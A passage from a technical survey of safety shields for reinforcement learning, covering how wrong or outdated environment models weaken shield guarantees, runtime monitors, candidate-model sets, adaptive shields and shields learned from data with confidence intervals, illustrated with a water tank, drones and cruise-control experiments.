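| The model allows for too much | The shield assumes up to 3 litres a second, but the pipe delivers at most 2 | Safe, but the learner may open the valve only up to level 90 | No |
| The model leaves something out | The shield assumes up to 2 litres a second, but the pipe can deliver 3 | The tank can overflow | Only when the level rises by more than 2 litres in a second |
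| The labels are wrong | The gauge always reads 5 litres too low | The shield lets the learner open the valve at a true level of 98 | No |
| The environment has changed | The water company raises the pressure after a year | The tank can overflow from then on | As for an omission |

The faulty gauge stays undetected because a constant error doesn't change the difference between two readings. The level still seems to rise by at most 2 litres a second, and the tank overflows at a reading of 95.

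A model that omitted a hazard from the start and one that became outdated later have the same effect on the shield. Könighofer and colleagues write that if the model wrongly treats a state as unproblematic, the shield will not protect the agent from reaching it. The two errors differ in whether tests before deployment can reveal them, since a test can show that a drone's map lacks a building but not that someone will put up a crane next month.

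### How wrong the tank's model can be

Let r be the true maximum inflow in litres per second. If the learner opens the valve at level 93 and nobody draws any water, the tank may contain 93 + 3r litres after three seconds. If r is 7/3, or about 2.33, that is 100 litres, so the tank is full even though the shield approved the action. Any higher inflow makes it overflow.

A smaller error does not cause an overflow as long as the shield keeps applying its limits. The upper limit in the shield's specification is 99 litres, one litre below the tank's capacity. This margin covers an error of just under a third of a litre a second over the three seconds the valve has to stay open. The model has to be more accurate when an action commits the agent for longer. If the valve had to stay open for only one second, the shield would let the learner open it at levels up to 97, and the same margin would cover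 an error of almost a litre a second.

A wrong model can fit the readings for months, so the error goes unnoticed. Suppose r has risen to 3, but the households draw 1 litre a second all day. The level then rises by 2 litres a second, as the model allows. The error becomes visible only when the households draw less, perhaps at night, which is also when the tank can overflow.

The first sign of an error can also come too late. Suppose the gauge rounds down to whole litres and r is 7/3. After the learner opens the valve at 93, the true levels are 95.33, 97.67 and 100, and the gauge shows 95, 97 and 100. The first two steps look like rises of 2 litres, so the tank is already full when a reading first contradicts the model. A gauge that showed tenths of a litre would have revealed the error after one second.

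### Why the restrictions lapse

Taken literally, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the safety game as won once a reading contradicts the abstraction, so the shield blocks nothing from then on. This happens even if the shield's limits would still have worked. With an inflow of 2.2 litres a second, for example, opening the valve at 93 litres leads to at most 99.6 litres, so the old limit's safety margin would have absorbed the error and prevented an overflow.

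A wrong model does not invalidate the correctness proof, because the proof rules out violations only until the environment behaves in a way the abstraction excludes. If the tank overflows even though its sensors and software worked, engineers can conclude that the model was wrong.

There is also an argument for lifting the restrictions. Suppose the inflow is 3 litres a second and the learner opened the valve when the level was 93. After one second, the level is 96. If the valve stays open for two more seconds, as the specification requires, the level will reach 102 and the tank will overflow. Only closing the valve at once can prevent this. An intact shield would block that action, while a lapsed shield would allow it but would also allow the learner to leave the valve open.

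A fallback takes this decision away from the learner. Könighofer and colleagues write that engineers must define one for when the agent ends up outside the winning region. It can be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or a rule that allows only the safest possible action. For the tank, the fallback might close the valve, even if this breaks the switching rule, and call an engineer. To be useful here, it would have to take effect as soon as a reading contradicts the model.

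A fallback also rests on assumptions. Braking is safe only if the tyres grip and nobody is driving close behind, and landing only if there is solid ground below. These assumptions are usually simpler than the full model and easier to check. The rule that allows only the safest action is less independent of the full model, because the shield computes which action is safest from that same model, which no longer matches the readings.

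### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can switch to a fallback only if it detects that its model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine learning with a runtime check of the model. They describe the environment with differential equations and use a theorem prover to show that a controller is safe under these equations. The controller is designed to permit several actions in most states, and the learner picks among them.

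The software derives two tests from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could have chosen a given action, so it acts as a shield. The model monitor checks whether the last observed change in the system's state fits the model's equations. For example, if a car at position p with speed v accelerates at rate A for t seconds, its new speed should be v + At and its new position p + vt + At²/2. The monitor compares these values with the measured ones.

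At each step, the algorithm applies the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state. If these fit the model, the learner must choose an action that passes the controller monitor. If they don't, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer call this speculation and consider it justified because the model used to rule out the other actions has proved inaccurate.

The restrictions therefore lapse here too, but they return as soon as a transition fits the model again, whereas a single contradiction permanently switches off the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues. But the safety guarantee doesn't necessarily return with them, because the disturbance may have left the system in a state from which no action is safe.

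Their experiments used a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. Let d be the gap between the cars and v the speed at which it is growing. The follower can widen the gap with a relative acceleration of A or close it with one of B, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may always widen the gap. It may close it only if

d + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0.

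The first three terms give the gap after T seconds, and the last gives the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. If both cars drive at the same speed, with A = B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the follower may close in from a gap of 2 metres or more. It uses one metre during that second and another while it slows to the other car's speed. If something suddenly shortened the gap by 2 metres at this point, the cars would collide whatever the follower did.

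Fulton and Platzer tested the effect of such jolts by shortening the gap by 2 units with 5% probability. The table shows how policies trained for 100,000 steps performed from 12,848 starting states.

| Environment | Learner | Crashes | Loses the leading car | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
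| With jolts | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With jolts | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes even when the model was wrong, but the policies were mostly safe because the follower fell behind, losing the leading car from about 96% of the starting states. Each jolt also contradicted the model only for a moment. In a further comparison, crashes rose from 3 when the chance of a jolt was 5% to 18 at 25% and 41 at 50%.

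The abstract of Fulton and Platzer's paper describes an agent that responds to a model violation by trying to return to states the model covers. Only one variant of the algorithm does this, by rewarding the learner for reducing its distance from the modelled behaviour. It crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41 at the highest rate of jolts, but the difference was only one or two states at the lower rates. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

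### Keeping several models

A fallback responds to an error after it appears. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a set of candidate models, each with its own verified controller. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every candidate. When an observation contradicts a candidate, the algorithm deletes that candidate and the restrictions that came only from it.

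Suppose the tank's engineers know that the pipe delivers 2, 2.5 or 3 litres a second, but not which, and they install a flow meter. Under the three models, the learner may open the valve at levels up to 93, 91.5 and 90 respectively. The learner has to start with the strictest limit, 90. The first time it opens the valve, the meter shows 2 litres a second, so the algorithm deletes the other two models and raises the limit to 93.

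The safety theorem requires the original set of candidate models to contain an accurate one. No observation contradicts the accurate model, so the algorithm never deletes it, and every action the algorithm permits is safe under that model. The theorem doesn't require anyone to know which candidate is accurate.

The learner can also actively search for the accurate model by choosing a safe action for which the candidates predict different results. If every state has a safe action that can expose each wrong candidate, the set almost surely shrinks to the accurate model. This doesn't work if the candidates are upper limits, such as "at most 2" and "at most 3 litres a second". Every observation that fits the first also fits the second, so if the first is accurate, the algorithm can never delete the second, which restricts the learner more.

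Software can generate candidates by changing a model and its safety proof together. For example, it can add noise to the equations or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. For the moving obstacle, it also changes the controller so the robot keeps clear of the whole circle.

In another cruise control experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. It stayed constant during each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the 2018 method caused 204 crashes, while the new method caused none and earned more reward. The 2018 method handles a constant error badly, probably because the error contradicts the model at nearly every step and so keeps lifting the restrictions. The new method had an advantage because its candidate models included the right one.

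If none of the candidate models is right, the shield can again stop restricting actions. Suppose the pipe delivers 4 litres a second. The first reading contradicts all three models and leaves the set empty. The shield allows an action if it is safe under every model in the set, and with no models left, every action meets this condition. The published algorithm has no fallback for this case.

A later change in the environment can have the same effect. If the algorithm deletes the 3-litre model in summer and the pressure rises in autumn, the set no longer contains the accurate model. The theorem covers only environments that one of the original models describes throughout. Fulton and Platzer also tested a variant that restores all the models whenever the agent finishes a subtask. In their example, a car first crosses an intersection where there is another car and then has to avoid a pedestrian.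 Restoring the models helps with changes between subtasks, but not with a change in the middle of one.

### Adapting to hidden changes

Listing candidates in advance is difficult if several properties can change at once. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a shield that adjusts its model while the robot is moving. In their simulations, gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia vary from one episode to the next, and the robot isn't told their values. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

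ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

The functions g₁ to gₖ are neural networks trained in advance on 1,000 episodes. During operation, the software adjusts only the weights b₁ to bₖ so that the predictions fit recent observations. If the floor becomes slippery, the weights change, which changes the shield's predictions. The policy also receives these weights as input.

If the robot is far enough from any hazard, the shield executes the policy's action without checking it. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then calculates

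safety score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ,

where Γ is an allowance for prediction errors and L limits how fast the safety margin can change with the state. The shield chooses among the actions with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it executes the sampled action with the highest score anyway.

The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bounds from past errors. In its basic form, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, it uses the 98th smallest error as the bound. This works if the next error comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. An adaptive version adjusts the bound as conditions change.

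Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of steps at which the robot violates its safety constraint. If the prediction error stays within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments, δ was 0.02. If a safe action is always available, ε̄ is 0 and the robot violates the constraint on at most 2% of steps, or 20 steps in 1,000. With ε̄ = 0.1 the bound is 11.8%, and with ε̄ = 1 it is 100%, which says nothing. Kwon and colleagues note that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

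This guarantee is much weaker than that of a classical shield with a correct model, and it depends on the learner. The shield considers only actions that the policy proposes, and a poor policy may not propose a safe one. The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow with each step. A fast robot may therefore be too close to an obstacle to stop by the time the shield detects the danger.

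Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in tests with two simulated robots and four tasks. Kwon and colleagues trained it with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested it with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. The method generally combined high reward with few violations, while the six established methods they compared it with either violated the constraint more often or earned less reward. Those six methods had the advantage of receiving the true hidden parameters.

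The method ran the full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task, and increased the running time by about 5% to 45%. Combining the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions gave the best results, and either part alone reduced violations less. Kwon and colleagues trained each method only three times per task and haven't yet tested theirs on physical robots. They warn of "false confidence" if users rely on the guarantee outside its assumptions, or if the training data hardly cover extreme conditions. They advise using the shield as one of several layers of protection. Könighofer and colleagues describe another kind of adaptation, in which the shield tightens or relaxes its risk threshold as the agent's behaviour changes, but a new threshold doesn't correct the model.

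### A missing transition in the fog

Omissions are harder to detect when the agent can't see the whole state. The shield then relies on its set of possible current states, which it updates using a graph of possible transitions. The dangerous error in this graph is a missing transition. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* says that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the graph is unfaithful.

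In one of the paper's grid worlds, each move takes the agent one cell forward or, with a probability of 0.1, two. All ordinary cells look the same, and the agent can recognise a trap only when it is in one. If the engineer leaves the two-cell moves out of the shield's model, the agent's true position may drop out of the shield's set of possible positions the first time it moves two cells. From then on, the shield may be checking actions for cells that the agent isn't in.

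In the grid world, the shield carries this mistake forward because it computes each new set of possible states from the previous one. If the agent could see its position, the next observation would correct the mistake. Here, an observation can expose the error only if it doesn't fit any state in the set, and an observation of a plain cell usually fits several. The agent may therefore enter the trap before there is any clear evidence of the error.

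### Can a good learner make up for a wrong shield?

A model-free learner's scores come from the real environment, which gives it an advantage over a shield with a fixed model. If the reward penalizes overflows, each overflow after the water pressure rises lowers the learner's score for opening the valve when the water level is high. The learner may in time become more careful than the shield, even without a model of the inflow. But it can learn this only from overflows, which the shield was supposed to prevent.

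Training behind a shield can also make the learner more vulnerable to errors in the model. If heating is cheapest when the tank is nearly full, a good learner will keep opening the valve close to level 93, because the shield has always made this safe. A random policy would do so less often. A learner that is better at exploiting the shield's limits is therefore likely to run into an error in them sooner.

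When the restrictions lapse, the risk is particularly high for a learner with a pre-shield, because its scores for blocked actions may still have their arbitrary starting values. The learner must then choose actions without the shield's restrictions in a situation it has no experience with.

The shield can even overrule a learner that is right. Suppose a drone is next to a building and the shield classifies west as the only safe move, but its map is old and omits a crane that now stands in the western cell. The learner has detected the crane in its camera images and chooses north, where the wind will blow the drone into the building with a probability of 0.1. A post-shield changes the move to west, and the drone is certain to hit the crane.

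Whether a particular learner compensates for a wrong shield is an empirical question. The safety guarantee doesn't cover this compensation, because the theorem requires an accurate model no matter how good the learner is. To rely on the learner's caution, an engineer would need a separate proof about its policy, and that proof would require the correct model that the shield lacks.

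## Can the shield's model be learned from data?

An operator who doesn't know how often the wind blows a drone into a wall can estimate the probability by counting the crashes in the flight log. But the estimate may be too low, so a shield computed from it doesn't guarantee the real drone's safety. Several methods from 2026 instead learn a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst case within that range. Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, and only if the data come from the environment where the drone will fly.

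### Why an estimate is not enough

The share of flights that crashed is a point estimate, a single value with no margin of error. Suppose flying north next to the building has a true crash probability of 0.1, and the log contains ten such flights. The chance that none of them crashed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If none did, the estimate is 0, and a shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 lets the learner fly north there without restriction.

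More data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 100 flights, the estimate is still below 0.1 in about 45% of possible logs. The errors also don't cancel across the map, because the shield selects actions by their estimates. If the city has 1,000 cells like this one, each with ten recorded flights, about 350 of them will have a clean record. The shield allows the drone to fly north in exactly those cells, and a learner searching for short cuts will find them.

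### From a number to a range

A confidence interval is a range that contains the true probability except in a small share of cases, τ. The most important case for safety is a harm that has never occurred in N trials. If its true probability were p, all N trials would go well with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute such intervals, takes as its upper bound the value of p at which this probability is only τ/2. It keeps the other half of τ for errors in the opposite direction. Solving for p gives

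upper bound = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

A simpler method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, extends the interval by √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on each side of the point estimate. With τ = 0.01, the two methods give these upper bounds for a harm that has never occurred:

| Trials without harm | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 0.051 |
| 20,000 | 0.00026 | 0.012 |

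*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals are typically tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality. The difference is large for rare harms. An operator using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 94,000 flights to reach the bound that Clopper–Pearson gives after 1,000.

If some flights did crash, the interval has a lower end above zero as well. Ten crashes in 100 flights give a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.176. An MDP with such intervals in place of exact probabilities is a robust MDP. To compute the smallest possible risk in it, the software lets an imaginary opponent choose the most harmful probabilities that the intervals permit:

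xₕ(s) = minₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where P ranges over the learned set and the probabilities for each action must still add up to 1. The uncertainty grows with every step. For a drone that spends three steps next to the building, the estimate of 0.1 gives a crash risk of 0.271, while the upper bound of 0.176 gives 0.44.

If the true probabilities lie inside the learned set, the true risk can't exceed the computed worst case, so a shield that keeps the worst case within the risk limit also keeps the real drone within it. As before, this holds for every learner. Suppose the limit is 5% and the confidence that the learned set contains the true probabilities is 95%. If many teams each collected their own data and built their own shield, at least 95% of the shields would keep the risk within 5%. The other teams would have misleading data, and their shields might exceed the limit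 on every flight. Averaged over all the teams, the risk on one future flight is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10%. An operator with 1,000 drones can't rely on that average, because all the drones use the same shield and share any error in it.

### Many transitions, and the ones nobody has seen

The guarantee requires every interval in the model to contain its true value. If each of ψ intervals misses with probability at most τ, the chance that at least one misses is at most ψτ. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual correction, which divides the permitted error probability among all the transitions. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval may miss with probability at most 0.00005. This widens the intervals less than one might expect. After 1,000 flights without a crash, the correction raises the upper bound on the crash probability from 0.0037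 to 0.0105, and with a million transitions the bound would be 0.017.

Transitions that never occurred in the data are a bigger problem. After 20,000 flights without a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability is still 0.00026. If the opponent may use that probability at every step, the risk is about 23% over 1,000 steps. Over an unlimited run it approaches 100%, however much data is collected, because no finite amount brings the bound to zero.

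The first solution is to assume that someone already knows the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. The software then gives every other transition a probability of zero. A person therefore still has to supply the graph, which is all that a classical shield needs, and only the probabilities come from the data.

The second way is to assume a minimum probability. Suppose the engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the transitions seen so far add up to more than 0.95, no other transition is possible. When an action has always had the same outcome, 104 trials are enough to rule out any other outcome with τ = 0.01. With a minimum of 0.001, it takes about 5,300 trials.

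This assumption can be wrong, just as a hand-written model can. Suppose a motor fails once in 10,000 flights, but the engineer has assumed a minimum probability of 0.001. There is a 59% chance that the 5,300 flights include no motor failure, in which case the software treats motor failures as impossible and removes them from the model.

### Who supplies the crashes?

An action's interval runs from 0 to 1 when there is no data about it, so a shield that assumes the worst case blocks any such action that could lead to harm, even if no crash has occurred. The shield can permit the action only after successful trials, and nobody knows in advance which trials will succeed. To permit flying north under a threshold of 0.05, someone first has to make the 104 flights. If the true risk is 0.1, the first crash will come on the tenth flight on average.

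Data about dangerous actions can come from a simulator, from harm that has already happened, or from a learner that takes risks while it trains. Learning a shield from such data is circular, because the shield is supposed to make exploration safe but an agent has to explore before the shield exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) rejects collecting data with an ordinary learner and then computing a shield, because nothing protects the agent during the collection.

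### Crashing in a simulator

The strongest guarantee comes from the version that uses a simulator. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state of the safety abstraction, compute Clopper–Pearson intervals corrected for the number of transitions, and build a shield for the resulting robust MDP. The shield carries a violation budget and checks it against the worst probabilities in the intervals. They prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the learned set. Under mild assumptions, they also prove that for any policy that is safe throughout the set, the shield allows one that earns almost as much reward.

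Their experiments covered three environments, each in two variants. In the first, an agent manages the buffer of a media stream and has to limit its use of a fast setting. The second is a grid of 15 by 15 cells with bombs, where the agent slips on 10% of its moves. The third is a *Pac-Man* maze with one ghost, whose safety abstraction has 4,624 states. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 95%.

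The experiments compared four shields: one used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals, with either a known graph or a known minimum probability. Both interval shields met the required safety level in the tests. The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples. With few samples, the interval shields earned less, and in some cases, such as the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the samples increased, the rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities.

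These tests are better evidence against point estimates than for the interval shields, so confidence in the interval shields has to come from the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with results averaged over three random seeds. In the ordinary version of *Pac-Man*, where the limit was 5%, a policy with twice the permitted risk would complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. Four of the six environments had a limit of 50%, which is far too lenient for most real uses.

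This method requires many samples and a simulator that can start from any state, including states next to a bomb. The grid has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples per cell-action pair add up to 22.5 million. If the transition graph is unknown, the correction also has to cover 225 × 225 × 5, or about 253,000, possible transitions. Crashes in the simulator do no harm, but the 95% confidence applies to the simulator. If the simulated wind is weaker than the wind in the city, more samples make the estimate of the simulated wind more precise but don't correct the difference.

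### Using the records of past harm

Hospitals, factories and drone operators often have records of what happened under an earlier policy. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of such records and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. Offline methods for safe policy improvement aim for a new policy that is unlikely to do worse than the old one. A common algorithm of this kind keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever the dataset has too few examples, even if that behaviour is dangerous.

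In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a shield to this procedure. They compute intervals from the dataset with Hoeffding's inequality, at 90% confidence for the whole model. They then calculate each action's worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target. The shield removes actions whose risk is above a threshold from both the new policy and the old one that the algorithm falls back on. They assume that the graph of the MDP, the rewards, and the safe and unsafe states are known.

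The experiments used four benchmarks: randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, a boat above a waterfall (26 states), a slippery frozen lake with holes (64 states), and a simplified *Pac-Man* with two ghosts (about 118,000 states). The risk threshold was 0.01 for *Pac-Man* and 0.2 for the others. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, and the reported results are the average over all runs and the average of the ten worst.

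The shield helped most when there was little data. In *Pac-Man*, even the ten worst runs with a shield did better on average than the typical run without one, whatever the size of the dataset. On the frozen lake, agents with little data didn't reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded agents avoided the holes while the unshielded ones risked falling in. With large datasets, the results with and without a shield were similar in most cases.

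Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from the rewards. In their benchmarks, only unsafe states give negative rewards, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters one. A policy with a positive average may still enter unsafe states, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties for occasional accidents. The shield also doesn't count earlier risks, so the total risk can exceed the threshold, as at the four gaps.

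With little data, the theorem may not apply, because it assumes that an action within the threshold always exists. The random MDPs have about 800 transitions if each action has four possible outcomes. Hoeffding's interval then extends more than 0.2 on each side of the estimate until the dataset contains about 121 examples of an action. In states where no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe. This rule is sensible and probably accounts for part of the benefit in small datasets.

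The offline method causes no new harm during training because it uses existing data, so any harm occurred when that data was collected. The policies that produced these datasets were partly random. The one for the boat acted at random 95% of the time, which would be too dangerous above a real waterfall. A careful operator's log would contain few examples of seemingly risky actions, so the shield would continue to block most of them, even those that are harmless.

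### Learning the model during training

Without a simulator or a log, the shield has to learn from the same steps as the learner. Two works from 2022 tried this with automata learning, which infers an automaton from observed sequences of actions and results. The algorithm in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) merges situations that have led to similar results, so the shield can block an action because a similar one went wrong elsewhere. The algorithm needs no graph, but it treats actions with no recorded result as safe, because the learner could otherwise hardly explore.

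Waga and colleagues' shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven benchmarks. The reduction was about 77% in a car racing game but only about 20% in a grid world with a second robot, where 5,623 such episodes remained. Their method guarantees safety only in the limit, once the learner has tried every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses a similar loop, learning each new model from data the agent gathered under the previous shield.

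Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph is known and learn only the probabilities. While a Q-learning agent explores, the software counts every transition, and after every 1,000 episodes it computes new intervals and a new shield. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still avoid harm over the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any within one percentage point of it.

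The shield starts with no data, so most actions look unsafe and it mainly relies on this fallback. If all the actions in a state look equally bad, the fallback permits all of them. A shield based on worst-case assumptions may therefore give little protection in the first 1,000 episodes, when the learner has the least experience.

Once the shield has data, it can also block the exploration that would improve it, because it can't distinguish actions that have proved dangerous from unfamiliar ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner take a random action on 5% of steps without checking it against the shield. A 20-step episode has a 64% chance of including at least one such action, so their design gives up the guarantee during training. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the learner tended to stop exploring after the shield had accepted one route. In two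 of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

The default intervals are a second reason there is no guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues use linearly updating intervals, which start wide and move towards the observed frequency as data arrive. According to *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), these intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data if the environment doesn't change. *What Are the Odds?* points out that they give no guarantee of the Clopper–Pearson kind. Starting from a range of 0 to 1 with the default settings, 100 crashes in 1,000 flights give an interval from 0.099 to 0.109. If the true probability is 0.1, the upper end will fall below it in about one such dataset in six. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which do have a guarantee for finite data but sometimes remained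 too wide to be useful.

They ran 21 configurations 100 times each. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. The unshielded learner was generally less safe, despite a strong penalty for violations. They also computed the probability that the finished policy, with its shield, causes harm in an episode:

| Environment | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
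|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1,665 | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Ant passing a predator | 400 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Field with sinkholes | 400 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Choice between two roads | 202 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

No update interval was best in every task. Updating the shield less often made the aircraft safer but the agent near the gravity well less safe. With frequent updates, that agent caused no harm, but its average reward was negative, compared with about 13 when the shield was updated only every 2,000 episodes. The shield's horizon, the number of steps ahead it covers, mattered when the agent chose between a safe road and one that gave more reward but carried a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and came to harm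 in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road.

### Is the learned model still independent of the learner?

In the simulator version, the learner doesn't help build the model. The software samples each action equally often, and the finished shield works with any learner. In the offline version, the model depends on the old policy, which determined what the records contain. In the adaptive version, the model depends on the learner, and the two influence each other throughout training. Brorholt and colleagues describe their Q-learning component as model-free but the algorithm as a whole as model-based.

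The learner's choices can distort which actions look safe. Suppose a drone has flown through one street 1,000 times and crashed 20 times, and has flown through another ten times without a crash. With τ = 0.01, the upper bound for the first street is below 0.04 and the bound for the second is 0.41. The shield therefore treats the first street as safer, even if the second is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect in the aircraft environment. The learner visited high-reward states more often, which narrowed the intervals for those states and made them look safer than unfamiliar ones. The shield then kept the learner on an imperfect route it had found early. In this environment, the shield that assumed the worst case didn't produce the safest policies.

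The intervals remain valid under this kind of distortion because the learner affects only how often it flies north, not how the wind affects each flight. If the recorded state contains everything that affects the outcome, reckless and timid learners will find the same crash probability, given enough flights. Valid intervals would then keep the shield safe whichever learner collected the data, and a one-sided learner would only make the shield more restrictive.

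Repeated updates make valid intervals harder to obtain. An interval with 90% confidence may be wrong in one case out of ten, and a shield that changes ten times has ten chances to be wrong. The simple correction for many transitions can also cover many updates, but each interval must then be wider. Ordinary intervals also assume that the number of flights is fixed in advance, while in practice it may depend on their results, for example if the learner abandons a street after an early crash. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because they hold for every sample size at once, but they are somewhat wider.

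The independence fails if the recorded state leaves out something that matters. Suppose that flying north is harmless in the morning but causes a crash 20% of the time in the afternoon, when the wind is stronger, and that the shield's model doesn't include the time of day. If a learner makes 1,000 morning flights without a crash, the shield gets an upper bound of 0.0053 on the crash probability. Another learner that flies in the afternoon has a true risk almost 40 times that bound. The shield's estimate depends on when the first learner flew, so replacing the learner can invalidate the model. With a faithful hand-written abstraction, the engineer could have replaced the learner without collecting any new data.

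## What changes if learner and shield share a model, or neither has one?

A learner behind a shield may plan with its own model or share one with the shield. In other systems, neither has a model of how actions change the environment. The safety guarantee depends on something different in each case.

| Arrangement | Who has a transition model? | What is the model for? | What does the guarantee rest on? |
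|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner with a shield | The shield | Blocking unsafe actions | The shield's model |
| Planner with a separate shield | Both, one each | The planner's model ranks actions, the shield's model blocks them | The shield's model |
| Planner and shield with one learned model | Both, jointly | Training the policy and blocking its actions | The shared model, sometimes with a backup controller supplied in advance |
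| Planner without a shield | The planner | Finding policies that come with a safety certificate | The planner's model |
| Learner with a cost critic as its shield | Neither | – | The accuracy of the critic |

### A planner beside a separate shield

Dyna-Q, one of the simplest model-based learners, keeps a table of scores, as Q-learning does, and a record of what followed each action. Between real steps, it replays transitions from this record and updates the scores as if the transitions had just happened. If someone moves an obstacle, the record becomes outdated, and the agent needs many more steps to correct it.

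*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) attaches a post-shield to a trained Dyna-Q agent. The learner and the shield use separate models. The learner's model, M, gives a next state and a reward for each state and action. The shield's model, F, lists every possible next state and contains no rewards. The engineer also has to supply a fallback controller that has a safe action for every state in a certain set and keeps the system within that set. The shield allows an action only if every next state listed in F is in the set.

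A simpler post-shield would replace a blocked action with a fixed one, such as standing still, but Jin and colleagues look for a better replacement. If the agent's preferred route is unsafe at any of the next N steps, the software copies the scores of all states within reach and simulates many moves among them. For each move, it passes the proposed action through the shield, takes the resulting reward and next state from M, and updates the copied score. The agent then picks the action with the best copied score, or occasionally a random one. The shield checks the chosen action against F before the robot moves. The original scores stay the same, so the agent can return to its old route if the obstacle disappears.

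The robot therefore uses M to choose among the safe actions, while F and the fallback controller determine which actions are safe. Jin and colleagues prove that the robot never violates its specification if it starts in a state that the fallback controller can handle. The proof uses only the final check against F, so an error in M may send the robot on a detour or round in circles but can't make it unsafe.

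In tests on small grids, new obstacles blocked the agent's best route after training. The model M still described the old layout, but the shield's check covered the new obstacles. Without a shield, the agent drove into an obstacle. With a simple shield, it stopped in front of one and stayed there. With the predictive shield, it moved in a loop when N = 0 but found a new route without retraining when N = 1. Averaged over several starting cells, the routes it found with N = 1 were about 6% longer than the shortest ones.

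In another test, a gate on the best route stayed shut until the third step. An agent that had retrained with the gate took a 13-step detour. The agent with the predictive shield started on the detour, turned back when the gate opened and arrived four steps earlier. Obstacles that move freely would be harder to shield against. One that can move a single cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the grid. A shield that allows for every possibility would therefore leave few routes open.

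### One learned model for both

If the learner learns a model anyway, the shield could use it too, and nobody would have to write a separate one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) tried this with Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed model of its environment and trains its policy on simulated experience. The "latent shield" uses the same model to simulate the proposed action and the policy's next moves several times. It overrides the action if too many of the simulated runs contain a violation.

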